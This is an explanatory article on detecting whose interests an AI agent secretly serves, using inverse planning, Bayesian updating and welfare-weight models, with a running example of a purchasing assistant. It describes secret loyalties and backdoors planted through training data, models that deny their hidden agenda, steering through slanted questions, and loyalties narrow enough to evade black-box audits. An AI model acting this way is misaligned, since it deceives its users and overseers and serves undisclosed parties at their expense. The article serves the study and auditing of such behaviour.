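# Inferring whose interests an AI agent secretly serves from whom it helps and harms

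## What it means for an AI to serve someone secretly

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking travel, writing code, screening documents or buying things. People who give work to an agent assume that it acts for them, but it may also be acting for someone else. A hidden beneficiary is a person or organisation whose interests an AI system advances without anyone disclosing this to those who use or oversee the system. Cognitive scientists use a method called inverse planning to infer an agent's goals from its actions, in which the observer works out which goals would make those actions sensible choices. They have used it to model how people judge whether one figure in an animation is helping or hindering another. Whether the same kind of inference could identify an AI system's hidden beneficiary is an open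 question.

An office might let an AI assistant order its supplies and find after six months that it bought from one vendor in four orders out of five, sometimes paying more than a rival charged. That record alone is weak evidence that the assistant secretly serves the vendor, because the vendor may deliver faster, or its listings may appear where the assistant tends to pick. Better evidence would come from orders in which the vendor's interests conflict with the office's. The office could check whether the assistant still chooses the vendor when a rival sells the identical item for less. It could also swap the names on two otherwise identical offers and see whether the assistant's choice changes. This second test uses a matched control, which is a test case identical to another except for whose interests are at stake. The office would also need to check whether the assistant helps the vendor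 in other ways, such as leaving a rival's discount out of its summaries.

The other routes matter because an auditor who examines only the final choice may find nothing wrong with it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a simulated shopping assistant that can favour a product purely through the questions it asks. The assistant asks about an attribute on which the favoured product excels. The shopper answers truthfully but never gets to mention something that matters more to them, and a recommender that doesn't know about any sponsor then suggests a worse product based on those answers. In this test, explicitly instructing the assistant to steer through questions had an effect, but a mild commercial instruction did not.

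### Principals and secret loyalties

In law and economics, the principal is the actor on whose behalf an agent acts. The office is the purchasing assistant's declared principal. If the assistant also works for the vendor, the vendor is an undeclared principal. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor is then both a principal and a hidden beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. "Hidden beneficiary" is the broader term, because a system can quietly benefit someone without anyone having arranged it.

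*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about AI systems that conceal their goals, lists three forms of loyalty. A system may promote the principal's interests at other people's expense. It may work better, or drop its usual restraints, when it believes a task comes from the principal. Or it may think too highly of the principal. Purchase records could expose an assistant that promotes its vendor's interests, but they would reveal nothing about one that only obeys its vendor unless the vendor had given it an order.

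Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from one narrow trigger to continuous assessment of every situation. Action space breadth is how freely the model can choose ways to serve the principal, from one fixed action to anything it judges useful. If both are narrow, the purchasing assistant buys the vendor's printer paper whenever an order form contains a certain code word, and otherwise behaves normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor. If both are broad, the assistant considers in every task whether it could help the vendor and chooses how to do so, for example by asking a slanted question or sending a late reminder about a rival's offer. A loyalty can also be narrow on one dimension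 and broad on the other, as when a code word triggers an open-ended effort on the vendor's behalf.

The model must do much more at the wide end. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon points out that the attacker there supplies only a goal. The model itself must represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of detection. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a similar scale for tampered models, from systematic political bias through basic backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They consider the bias the least worrying because ordinary evaluations find it fairly easily.

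The working example so far is towards the narrow end. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built planted-loyalty models, which researchers train to secretly favour someone so that they can test detection methods on a known answer. The activation condition, the circumstance in which the loyalty affects behaviour, was a user whose extreme views would benefit one particular politician if the user acted on them. The model encouraged such users to act. The training data also included conversations in which the same sort of extremism would have favoured a different politician, and these taught the model to refuse in such cases.

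These two dimensions determine what evidence an observer can find. A narrow activation condition makes evidence rare, and almost all of the model's ordinary behaviour is uninformative. Broad activation spreads the evidence over thousands of tasks, and if the model also chooses its own means, it may never repeat an act. The acts are then linked by who gains from them. Inverse planning suits that situation in principle, because it defines helping by its effect on another agent's goals. In *Help or Hinder*, a 2009 paper on how people infer social goals, Ullman, Baker and colleagues count pushing someone towards a target, clearing an obstacle and stepping aside as possible forms of helping.

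### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose the office runs its checks and finds that the assistant does favour the vendor. At least four histories could lie behind that.

Someone may have planted a loyalty in an AI assistant. For instance, an employee of the vendor could secretly add training examples that teach the assistant to advance the vendor's interests.

The company that runs the assistant may instead have written the preference into its standing instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Loyalty in agency law requires that all the benefits of an agent's actions go to the principal, so an agent with such instructions works partly for the platform. If users and overseers can read the instruction, the loyalty is overt, and Kwon and colleagues think that governance,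 market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with loyalties of this kind. If the platform keeps the instruction from the buyer, the favoured sellers become hidden beneficiaries, even though nobody changed the model's training. The purchases can be the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out who could read the instruction to tell an open preference from a concealed one.

Training can also produce a bias that nobody intended. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models in a mock web shop that displayed eight products in a grid, with their positions shuffled at random. All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right side. An update to the Gemini model had switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A vendor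 whose listing happened to be in a favoured position would have looked like a hidden beneficiary until the model changed. Random shuffling exposes this kind of bias because the model keeps favouring the same position when the vendor moves.

Some unplanned biases favour a particular person. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that models tilted their business advice towards increasing a chief executive's bonus when told they worked for that executive. In one reasoning trace, a model calculates that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lift operating income past a $9.8 million target and so earn the executive $250,000. The models could mention the bonus openly and treat it as a business reason. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that a full loyalty might also arise by accident, for instance if "advance the CEO's interests" happened to predict reward during training, and that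 something like this may explain why the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering.

The remaining possibility is that the benefit to the vendor is a side effect. The assistant may pick whichever offer has the least packaging, and the vendor may happen to use the least. The same essay gives the case of a principal who cares about animal welfare. An AI that cares about animals for their own sake will benefit this person, but only an AI that promotes animal welfare because the principal wants it counts as secretly loyal. If the principal's interests changed, the secretly loyal AI would change what it promotes, while the other would keep helping animals. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg draw the same distinction in judgements about people, arguing that whether someone helped depends on both what they intended and what difference their action made. A benefit to the vendor shows that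 the assistant's choice made a difference, but not what the assistant intended.

Behaviour is better evidence about some of these four than others. Well-chosen tests can distinguish an assistant that follows the vendor's interests from one that follows a grid position or a packaging rule. They can hardly show whether a loyalty was deliberate, because a planted and an accidental loyalty to the same vendor may produce identical choices. So even a successful inference from behaviour would identify the beneficiary but not anyone responsible. Evidence about origin has to come from elsewhere. According to the essay on schemer motivations, deliberate tampering can leave traces in logs, training data and records of changes to the model.

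### Why watch behaviour at all

A model with a secret loyalty may deny it when asked. Lamerton and Roger got no admission by direct questioning until the questioner knew whose side to ask about. An informal entry to a July 2026 hackathon, *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, describes a small model with a planted loyalty that denied having any hidden agenda. The same model then recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company and made excuses for market concentration by another, in scenarios that differed only in the company's name. One weekend's test of one model is thin evidence, but it shows how comparing matched scenarios can reveal favoritism that direct questioning misses. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) raises the worry that users, too, will struggle to tell advice that serves them from advice that serves a sponsor.

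The other alternative is to look inside the model, and those who have access should do so. Most outsiders don't have it. A customer, a journalist or a rival firm typically sees only the model's inputs and outputs, which auditors call black-box access. Lamerton and Roger cite Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, so people often have to rely on behaviour even though they would prefer other evidence.

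Kwon observes that the list of actors to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal is large but finite: states, corporations, powerful individuals, and AI laboratories. This makes the task more manageable because an investigator can check each candidate in turn, though each check takes a good deal of testing.

### From choices to goals

To weigh evidence between candidates, inverse planning uses Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. For example, a hotel guest might ask the concierge where to eat, and he can send her to the Anchor or the Bell. He may be honest, or he may secretly be helping the Anchor's owner.

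A reward function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. Suppose the guest would enjoy the Bell 1.4 points more than the Anchor, but the Anchor's owner would gain 2.8 points if the guest ate there. The honest concierge counts only the guest's enjoyment, so the Bell is ahead by 1.4. The disloyal one counts the owner's gain as heavily as the guest's, so the Anchor is ahead by 1.4. An agent's welfare weight is how much it counts another party's gain in its own choices. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes the same kind of weight in Ullman and colleagues' model, where it is positive for an agent that helps, negative for one that hinders and zero for one that is indifferent.

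People and machines do not always pick what they value most. The softmax choice rule allows for this by making the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. At β = 0 the concierge chooses at random, and at a very high β he almost always picks the option he values most. At β = 1 the honest concierge sends the guest to the Anchor about 20% of the time and the disloyal one about 80%. Allouah and colleagues fitted a rule of this form to AI shopping agents.

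Those two percentages are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio: a recommendation of the Anchor is four times more probable from a disloyal concierge than from an honest one. The prior is the probability that the guest gives to disloyalty before hearing any recommendation. If she thinks one concierge in ten has such an arrangement, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

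posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The resulting odds are 4 to 9, so her posterior, the probability after the evidence, is about 31%. If the concierge sends a second, similar guest to the Anchor, and decides afresh each time, the odds rise to 16 to 9 and the posterior to about 64%.

This calculation compares only two hypotheses. A third concierge might honestly but wrongly believe that guests prefer the Anchor, and also recommend it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio between him and the disloyal concierge is 1, and it would stay at 1 after any number of further dinners. A change in who gains would distinguish them. If the owner sold the Anchor to a stranger, the disloyal concierge would start recommending the Bell, while the mistaken one would carry on as before. The purchasing assistant poses the same problem, with its look-alikes in place of the mistaken concierge.

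### Near neighbours in the research

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have applied a help-or-hinder inverse-planning model to an AI system with a hidden beneficiary. Any case for or against the method must therefore rest on related evidence, including several lines of work that come close to doing this.

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) asks whose preferences an AI carries out when it chooses for a person. It treats the AI's choices as a mixture of the person's preferences and the AI's own, and proves conditions under which an analyst can recover both. It tests no AI system, and its model includes no outside party. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian inference to a real language model. It compares the model's outputs with those of an untreated version and computes a posterior over the reward functions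 that might explain the difference. It looks for objectives such as low toxicity and helpfulness, and does not include anyone's welfare in the calculation.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) does consider welfare. It estimates how heavily each agent weighs the rewards of others from how the agents play simulated games. For simplicity, it assumes that an agent gives the same weight to everyone it meets. Loyalty means giving one party more weight than the rest, so the model would need a separate weight for each party to represent a hidden beneficiary.

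Another July 2026 hackathon project, 2vane's prototype detector *LoyalLens*, comes closest to measuring a welfare weight in a model with a planted loyalty. It scored how far a model's decisions favoured a fictional company and separated a constant preference for the company from sensitivity to how much the company had at stake. The method requires more access to the model than outsiders normally have, and it is not inverse planning. The planted models had the constant preference, but the company's stakes did not drive their choices. An inference method that assumes a welfare weight would predict more favouritism at higher stakes, so it might fit such models badly.

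## How a model infers helping, hindering and alliance from actions

The concierge example assigned each restaurant a number of points for the guest and for the Anchor's owner. Most actions don't come with such values. A step to the left or a question to a supplier helps someone only through what it makes possible later. To judge such an action, an observer needs a model of how agents plan. Ullman and colleagues built one in 2009 for a very small world, and later researchers have kept its basic design.

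### The helper in the maze

Two agents, Small and Large, move around a maze that contains a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. Small wants to reach either the flower or the tree. It cannot push anything, and about four in ten of its moves fail. Large's moves never fail, and it can push the boulder and Small. Large may want the flower or the tree for itself, or it may want Small to succeed or fail.

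The model treats each agent as solving a Markov decision problem, the standard mathematical description of planning step by step under uncertainty. The problem specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each state and action. In some versions, Small receives a reward only on its goal square, as with a drinking fountain. In others, the reward fades with distance from the goal, as with a flower that people can enjoy from across the room. Every action carries a penalty, which is 1 for a move and 0.1 for staying put.

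When Large has a social goal, a goal defined by Small's success or failure, its reward is

reward to Large = ρ × (expected reward to Small) − cost of Large's action

The number ρ is the weight Large gives to Small's welfare. It is positive if Large is a helper and negative if Large is a hinderer. The formula has no term for pushing, blocking or any other particular behaviour.

Small's expected reward depends on what Small will do next, so the model solves Small's problem first. It assumes that Small expects Large to move roughly at random, with low-penalty moves more likely than high-penalty ones. It then solves Large's problem, treating Small's probable moves as part of the environment. This gives each of Large's actions a value that includes both immediate and later rewards. The softmax choice rule, with β set to 2, turns those values into probabilities.

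Suppose Large can either push Small onto the flower, which adds 1 to Small's expected reward, or stay put. For a helper with ρ = 2, pushing is worth 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and staying is worth −0.1, so the helper pushes with probability 0.90. For an indifferent agent with ρ = 0, pushing is worth −1 and staying is still worth −0.1, so the probability of a push is 0.14. For a hinderer with ρ = −2, pushing is worth −3, and the probability is about 0.003. A push is therefore roughly six times as probable from a helper as from an indifferent agent, and roughly 300 times as probable as from a hinderer.

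Now suppose Small was almost at the flower already, so the push adds only 0.1 to its expected reward. The helper's probability of pushing drops to 0.20, and the likelihood ratio between helping and indifference from six to 1.4. In one of Ullman and colleagues' scenarios, Large nudges Small one step towards a goal that Small was about to reach anyway, then wanders off to the tree. Under their model, this is almost no evidence of helping, though viewers took it as strong evidence. By the same logic, an assistant that sends a vendor an order the vendor was bound to get reveals very little about its loyalties.

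The observer usually has a further problem, which is that Small's goal is also unknown. A push onto the flower helps Small if Small wants the flower and hinders it if Small wants the tree. If the push costs a tree-seeker as much as it gains a flower-seeker, the two stories predict the push equally well. Small's own movements have to break the tie, for instance if it was heading for the flower before Large arrived. So the model scores combinations of goals:

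P(both agents' goals | all actions) ∝ P(all actions | both agents' goals) × P(both agents' goals)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the probability that Large is helping by adding up the probabilities of every combination in which Large helps, across Small's possible goals and a range of strengths for Large's concern. In one scenario, Large walks across both the flower and the tree, so it might want one of them for itself. Then it steps off the flower and into Small's path. An agent that wanted the flower would have stayed on it, so this step makes hindering the most probable explanation.

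An auditor of an AI system can rarely use the beneficiary's behaviour in this way. The vendor's actions may not appear in the purchasing assistant's logs, so the auditor would have to use other information, such as the vendor's prices and margins, to learn what the vendor stood to gain.

Even a perfect observer sometimes cannot tell whom an agent serves from its actions. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* describes an animation with a helpful robot and a cube of cheese whose goal is to sit on a pink tile. Because the cheese is already on pink, the robot doesn't need to help and goes to a green tile that it wants for itself. An inverse planner watching this cannot tell whether the robot cares about the cheese. Similarly, an assistant that secretly serves a vendor would look loyal to its user in a month when that vendor had the best offers anyway.

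### Why a list of signs falls short

An alternative is to detect helping from a list of visual cues. Ullman and colleagues built a competing model this way, using ten cues such as how far Large had just moved and whether its distance from Small was shrinking.

However, helpful actions can look very different from each other. Large has to approach Small to push it, but back away to let it pass. These actions are alike only in that Small can expect more reward afterwards, and the equation for Large's reward covers them all without listing them. Cues can still work well in the setting they came from, but when Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to mazes without a movable boulder and then tested it on mazes with one, it agreed poorly with viewers' judgments.

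Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum made an earlier version of the argument, about chasing and fleeing, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008). They point out that an agent trapped in a corner may have to run towards its pursuer to get away. They showed people two dots moving along the same paths while varying the gaps in the surrounding walls. If a dot heads towards the other despite an open exit behind it, it is probably trying to approach. Without that exit, the same movement is ambiguous, because the only way out may lie past the other dot. A rule based on distance gives the same answer in both cases.

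Audits can suffer from the same weakness. A checklist for the purchasing assistant might include recommending the vendor too often and leaving out rivals' discounts. An assistant that steers shoppers through its choice of questions would pass until someone added slanted questions to the list. An inverse-planning model could count a slanted question as help for the vendor without that addition, but only if the analyst could calculate how the question affects the vendor's sales. That is much harder than in the maze, where the researchers wrote the rules and know exactly what every move leads to.

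### Adding physics

One way to relax the proviso is to put a simulator inside the model. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, made 500 short animations of pairs of agents in a two-dimensional world with simulated physics. The agents differ in size and strength, see only part of the scene, and can grab objects and carry them around walls. As the paper puts it, helping "can take a virtually unlimited number of forms" in such a world. A social weight α takes one of three values:

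reward = (1 − |α|) × (progress on own goal) + α × (progress on the other's goal) − cost

At α = 0 the agent pursues its own goal. At α = 1 it gives up that goal and works for the other agent, and at α = −1 it works against the other agent.

The inference method SIMPLE starts with a set of guesses about two agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. It feeds each guess to a planner and a physics engine, which simulate how the agents would move if the guess were right. The closer the simulated movements are to those in the animation, the more probable the guess. SIMPLE then finds a stretch of the animation where a guess fits badly, proposes a revision based on that stretch, and repeats the process. On 100 test animations with known answers, it correctly identified 87% of the goals and 88% of the relationships (friendly, adversarial or neutral). The highest scores from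 two neural networks were 49% on goals and 77% on relationships.

Inferring an agent's strength along with its goals is useful in audits. An agent that fails to move a heavy object for its partner may be unwilling, or it may be weak. Similarly, when the purchasing assistant misses a rival's discount, it may have left the discount out on purpose, or it may be bad at finding discounts. An auditor could measure that ability separately, on orders where the suspected vendor has nothing at stake, and then check whether the assistant misses discounts more often when the vendor stands to gain.

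A later version of the work, *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested models on scenes in which two agents want the same object in different places. Both hold on to it and pull, so they move together, much as two agents carrying it would. A neural network called SocialGNN misclassified the relationship in every one of these scenes, often labelling the rivals as collaborators. SIMPLE got the relationship right in 91% of the scenes but the agents' goals in only 59%. It tended to infer that an agent wanted to thwart its rival when the agent wanted the object for its own purpose. An analyst could likewise infer that an assistant wants to hurt the office when the harm is only a side effect of its choices.

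SIMPLE is also slow, because every guess requires new simulations. Applying it to an AI agent would mean replacing the physics engine with a model of how customers, suppliers and readers react to the agent's actions, which is harder to write than the physics of discs on a plane.

### From one beneficiary to many

In PHASE an agent that helps drops its own goal entirely, and in Ullman and colleagues' maze Large wants either an object or something for Small, never both. Neither scheme fits an assistant that does a decent job for the office while leaning towards a vendor. The natural extension is a weighted sum over everyone whom the action might affect:

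U(a) = w₁g₁(a) + w₂g₂(a) + … + wₙgₙ(a) − c(a)

Here U(a) is the agent's utility from action a, gₖ(a) is party k's gain from that action, wₖ is the agent's welfare weight on that party, and c(a) is the cost of acting. The observer tries to infer all the weights. The office should have a large positive weight. A hidden beneficiary would appear as a positive weight on a party to whom the assistant should be indifferent, given its stated job. The observer can infer only relative weights, because doubling all the weights and the cost while halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. It is therefore convenient to fix the user's weight at 1.

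Economists have long made similar inferences about governments. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces the practice to work such as Christiansen's in 1977, which inferred how much a government values each person's welfare from its tax policy. The theory of optimal taxation works in the other direction, starting from those values and working out the best tax.

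In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) give a fully detailed version of the method for two parties. A chooser picks between two ways of dividing points with a passive partner. The chooser's utility function has a weight for their own points, a weight for the partner's, and terms for disliking having fewer or more points than the partner. An observer starts with a probability distribution over a continuous range of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice. In 945 simulated pairings of 24 choices each, the observer's final estimates of how much the chooser cared about the partner correlated at 0.89 with the true values. The estimates were less accurate when choosers behaved erratically.

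How much an observer can infer about a chooser's motives depends on the options available. The observer learns nothing from a choice between two identical divisions of points. Selfish, competitive and public-spirited choosers would all take an option that gives the chooser 4 extra points and the partner 2, so taking it doesn't distinguish them. But if the chooser must give up 2 points for the partner to gain 4, the public-spirited chooser accepts and the selfish one refuses. Orders in which the vendor's interests conflict with the office's are informative for the same reason.

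Stanley and colleagues also warn that a utility function can only reveal motives for which it has a term. If it has no term for altruism, a chooser's concern for others is mistaken for dislike of inequality. Similarly, if an auditor leaves the real beneficiary off the list of candidates, the model may assign that beneficiary's weight to an innocent party that tends to gain at the same time.

Researchers have begun to fit such weights to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates utilities from models' choices between outcomes and uses them to calculate exchange rates, or how much of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. An AI system's choices can therefore yield a set of weights for many parties, though these weights may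 not be fixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context changes which countries a model prefers, so a weight an auditor measures in a test may not hold in the office.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use a model's play in games about shared resources to estimate how heavily it weighs its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimate several departures from good play, including planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and occasional random lapses. A model may cooperate out of concern for its partner, in the hope of getting something back, or because it has misjudged what the partner will do, so an analyst who assumes perfect play will attribute mistakes to preferences.

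Abels and colleagues also gave the models standard preference tests, but the results did not consistently predict how the models played. The parameters they fitted in one game did help predict play in the others. This is a reason to infer an assistant's weights from tasks like its real work rather than from a questionnaire about its priorities. But their method, like Villin and Dimitrakakis's, has no separate weight for each party.

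Some commercial systems could contain such weights by design. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a platform that chooses among configurations for AI-written advertising using a weighted sum of the utilities of two advertisers and the user. Raising the user's weight 25-fold, from 0.2 to 5, changed which configuration came out best and increased the user's average utility by about 9%, from 60.02 to 65.62. Estimating that weight from users' results alone would therefore be hard.

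### The purchasing assistant, one order at a time

A small version of the purchasing problem shows how evidence builds up. For each order, the assistant chooses between two offers. Offer A is worth 2 to the user and nothing to vendor V. Offer B is worth 1 to the user and 2 to V. Both take the same effort, and β is 1.

An assistant that serves only the user values A at 2 and B at 1. The softmax rule gives B a probability of

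exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)) = 0.27

If the assistant gives V's interests the same weight as the user's, it values A at 2 and B at 1 + 2 = 3, so it picks B with probability 0.73. Each B is therefore 2.72 times as probable if the assistant is loyal to V as it is otherwise, and each A is 2.72 times less probable. The observer multiplies the odds of loyalty by 2.72 for every B and divides them by 2.72 for every A. The overall change in the odds depends only on the number of Bs minus the number of As, whatever the order or total number of purchases.

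Suppose the prior odds of loyalty are 1 to 1,000. If the assistant has bought B six more times than A, the odds rise to about 0.4 to 1. A lead of seven raises them to 1.1 to 1, and a lead of ten to 22 to 1. A loyal assistant still buys A about a quarter of the time, so it takes about fifteen orders on average to build up a lead of seven. These figures depend on the prior odds and on β.

An auditor who raises the alarm as soon as the odds pass even will often be wrong. Suppose there are 1,001 offices with one assistant each, and exactly one assistant is loyal to V. That assistant will eventually reach a lead of seven. Each of the 1,000 honest assistants has about one chance in 1,100 of ever reaching it by luck, so on average 0.9 of them will reach it too. Almost half of the alarms raised at a lead of seven would therefore be false.

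The office may also want to know how much weight the assistant puts on V. If that weight is w, then B is worth 2w − 1 more than A to the assistant. At w = 0.5 the two offers are worth the same, and the assistant picks each half the time. If it chose B in 60 of 100 orders, the best estimate of w would be 0.7, plus or minus about 0.2. That is well above zero but probably less than the weight it puts on the user.

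Adding a second vendor, W, turns the exercise into a search among suspects. Let W make an offer C that is worth 1 to the user and 2 to W, so that it mirrors V's offer. The probabilities of each choice are then:

| Whose gains the assistant counts | Picks A | Picks B (good for V) | Picks C (good for W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| User and V equally | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| User and W equally | 24% | 9% | 67% |

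A purchase of B now triples the odds that the assistant is loyal to V rather than to nobody, and multiplies the odds of V against W by more than seven. It also makes loyalty to W less likely. A purchase of A makes both loyalties less likely but doesn't change the odds of V against W. The method can distinguish V from W here because no offer benefits both.

The example is convenient because someone has already written down the options and what each is worth to everyone. If offer A was out of stock, buying B reveals nothing about whom the assistant favors. When the assistant writes a summary of the market, the options are all the other summaries it could have written. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, address the problem of identifying the options in stories about everyday life. Two people who share one burrito are probably close,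 but the evidence is weaker if the food truck had run out of everything else. Chen and colleagues have a language model propose the actions that the pair could have taken instead. A separate step, also run with a language model, scores every action for how well it satisfies the pair's goal, how much effort it takes and how much closeness it involves. An ordinary inverse-planning model then uses these scores to infer how close the two people are.

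An auditor could use the same arrangement, with one model drafting alternative summaries and another estimating what each would be worth to the user and to every vendor. Neither should be the model under suspicion, which might leave out the alternatives that would incriminate it.

### Who is on whose side

A welfare weight describes one agent's attitude to a party that may do nothing, but sometimes the beneficiary acts too. For example, the office's assistant might negotiate with a sales agent that works for V, while an agent for W bids against the sales agent. The observer then has to work out which of the three agents are working together.

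Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, developed a model for this called Composable Team Hierarchies. It builds descriptions of alliances from three operations:

- Joint planning treats a team as a single agent that controls all its members and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each member then carries out its part.
- Best response has one agent plan for itself, taking the behaviour of everyone else as fixed.
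- Replacement does the fixing. It writes the plans of some agents into the rules of the game, and the remaining agents face a smaller game in which those plans are a predictable part of the surroundings.

These operations can be nested, with the output of one used as the input to the next. Suppose B and C plan jointly to beat A, whom they expect to play naively. Replacement makes their plan part of the environment, and best response then gives A's counter-move. The result models an A who has noticed that B and C are ganging up. Such an alliance requires at least three agents, because two agents can only cooperate or compete with each other.

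The observer infers alliances by computing how probable each agent's moves are under each possible alliance structure and applying Bayes' rule, multiplying the probabilities move by move. Shum and colleagues tested this on hunting scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two must close in on it at once. A hunter who goes after a stag is therefore counting on a partner, and a single move was often enough to reveal the team. In one scene, B and C seem to be cornering a stag together until C turns aside at the last moment to take a hare, and the inferred probability that they are allied drops sharply.

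Suppose that, in the negotiation, the office's assistant tells V's sales agent the highest price the office would pay. This is a blunder if the assistant is choosing its best response on the office's behalf, but it makes sense if the assistant is following a joint plan with V's agent. The disclosure therefore raises the probability that the two are allied. The increase is smaller if honest assistants often make such blunders.

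The method scales poorly as agents are added, as Shum and colleagues acknowledge. Three agents can form teams in five ways, counting the case in which everyone works alone, and ten agents can do so in 115,975 ways, before counting nested teams. Shum and colleagues also acknowledge that punishment and dislike do not fit easily into the present version. Joint planning counts every team member's reward equally, so it cannot represent an assistant that only partly favours V. If V never acts in the record, the observer has no moves by V to check against a joint plan, so welfare weights suit that case better.

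Neither approach covers everything that people mean by a relationship. Chen and colleagues model closeness separately from concern for another's welfare, because members of a political party may be strongly invested in one another's success but remain on formal terms. A welfare weight would also fail to identify an assistant that only obeys its vendor, because the assistant would place about zero weight on the vendor's welfare until it received an order.

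## When behaviour cannot tell one beneficiary from another

An office that compares offers from vendors V and W can tell after a few orders which one its assistant serves, provided that no offer benefits both vendors. Real orders may never meet that condition. If V and W always gain together, no amount of observation will show which vendor the assistant serves, even if the office knows exactly how reliably the assistant chooses and what every offer is worth to everyone. A beneficiary is identifiable if unlimited observation of behaviour would single it out, so neither vendor is identifiable in this case.

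Most of the relevant proofs come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It shares much of its mathematics with inverse planning. Because the theorems are about rewards, an analyst who applies them to a secret loyalty has to treat the vendors' gains as part of the assistant's reward. Nobody appears to have checked how well that works for a real AI system.

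### Many rewards, one pattern of behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is trivial, because an agent that always maximises its reward will act the same way if someone doubles all its rewards or adds the same amount to each. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as a matter of units, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also note that an agent with no preferences could behave in any way, so no experiment on a perfect maximiser can rule out indifference. Experiments can rule it out if the agent follows the softmax choice rule, because an indifferent softmax agent would choose evenly among its options.

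A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a softmax agent that plans ahead, and an observer who knows the probability of every action in every situation. The observer doesn't know the value of each situation, meaning the total reward that the agent expects from there on. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign these values arbitrarily and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly:

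r(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the situations that a leads to)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, v(s) is the value that the observer has assigned to that situation, and γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. With 100 situations and five actions in each, there are 500 unknown rewards. The observed probabilities supply only 400 independent facts, because the five probabilities in each situation must sum to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free. More data would make the 400 facts more precise but would not add to them. The economists Magnac and Thesmar established this limit in 2002 for models of consumer and business decisions, as Kang (2026) recounts in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

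Because of this freedom, an observer may be unable to tell which beneficiary an assistant serves. Suppose the assistant draws up a shortlist and then buys from a vendor on it. A referral firm receives 2 points when V reaches the shortlist, but must return them if the office buys elsewhere. V makes a profit of 2 points if it wins the order. Once V is on the shortlist, an assistant that serves V values a purchase from V at 2 and any other purchase at 0, while an assistant that serves the referral firm values them at 0 and −2. The gap is 2 in both cases. Over the whole transaction, V and the referral firm each gain 2 if V wins the order and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant cares equally about gains today and next week, it therefore behaves the same at every step whichever of them it serves.

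The office could tell them apart by changing the rules. If the referral firm could keep its fee whether or not the office bought from V, an assistant that served the firm would still put V on the shortlist but would have no reason to buy from V afterwards.

### What each kind of data leaves out

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. If an agent always takes its best option, its choices show which option is best but very little about how much better it is. An assistant that always prefers V's offer to a rival's may value it slightly more or far more. A softmax agent makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so its error rate shows how close they are. For the same reason, noisy comparisons between outcomes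 can carry more information than perfect ones, though this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

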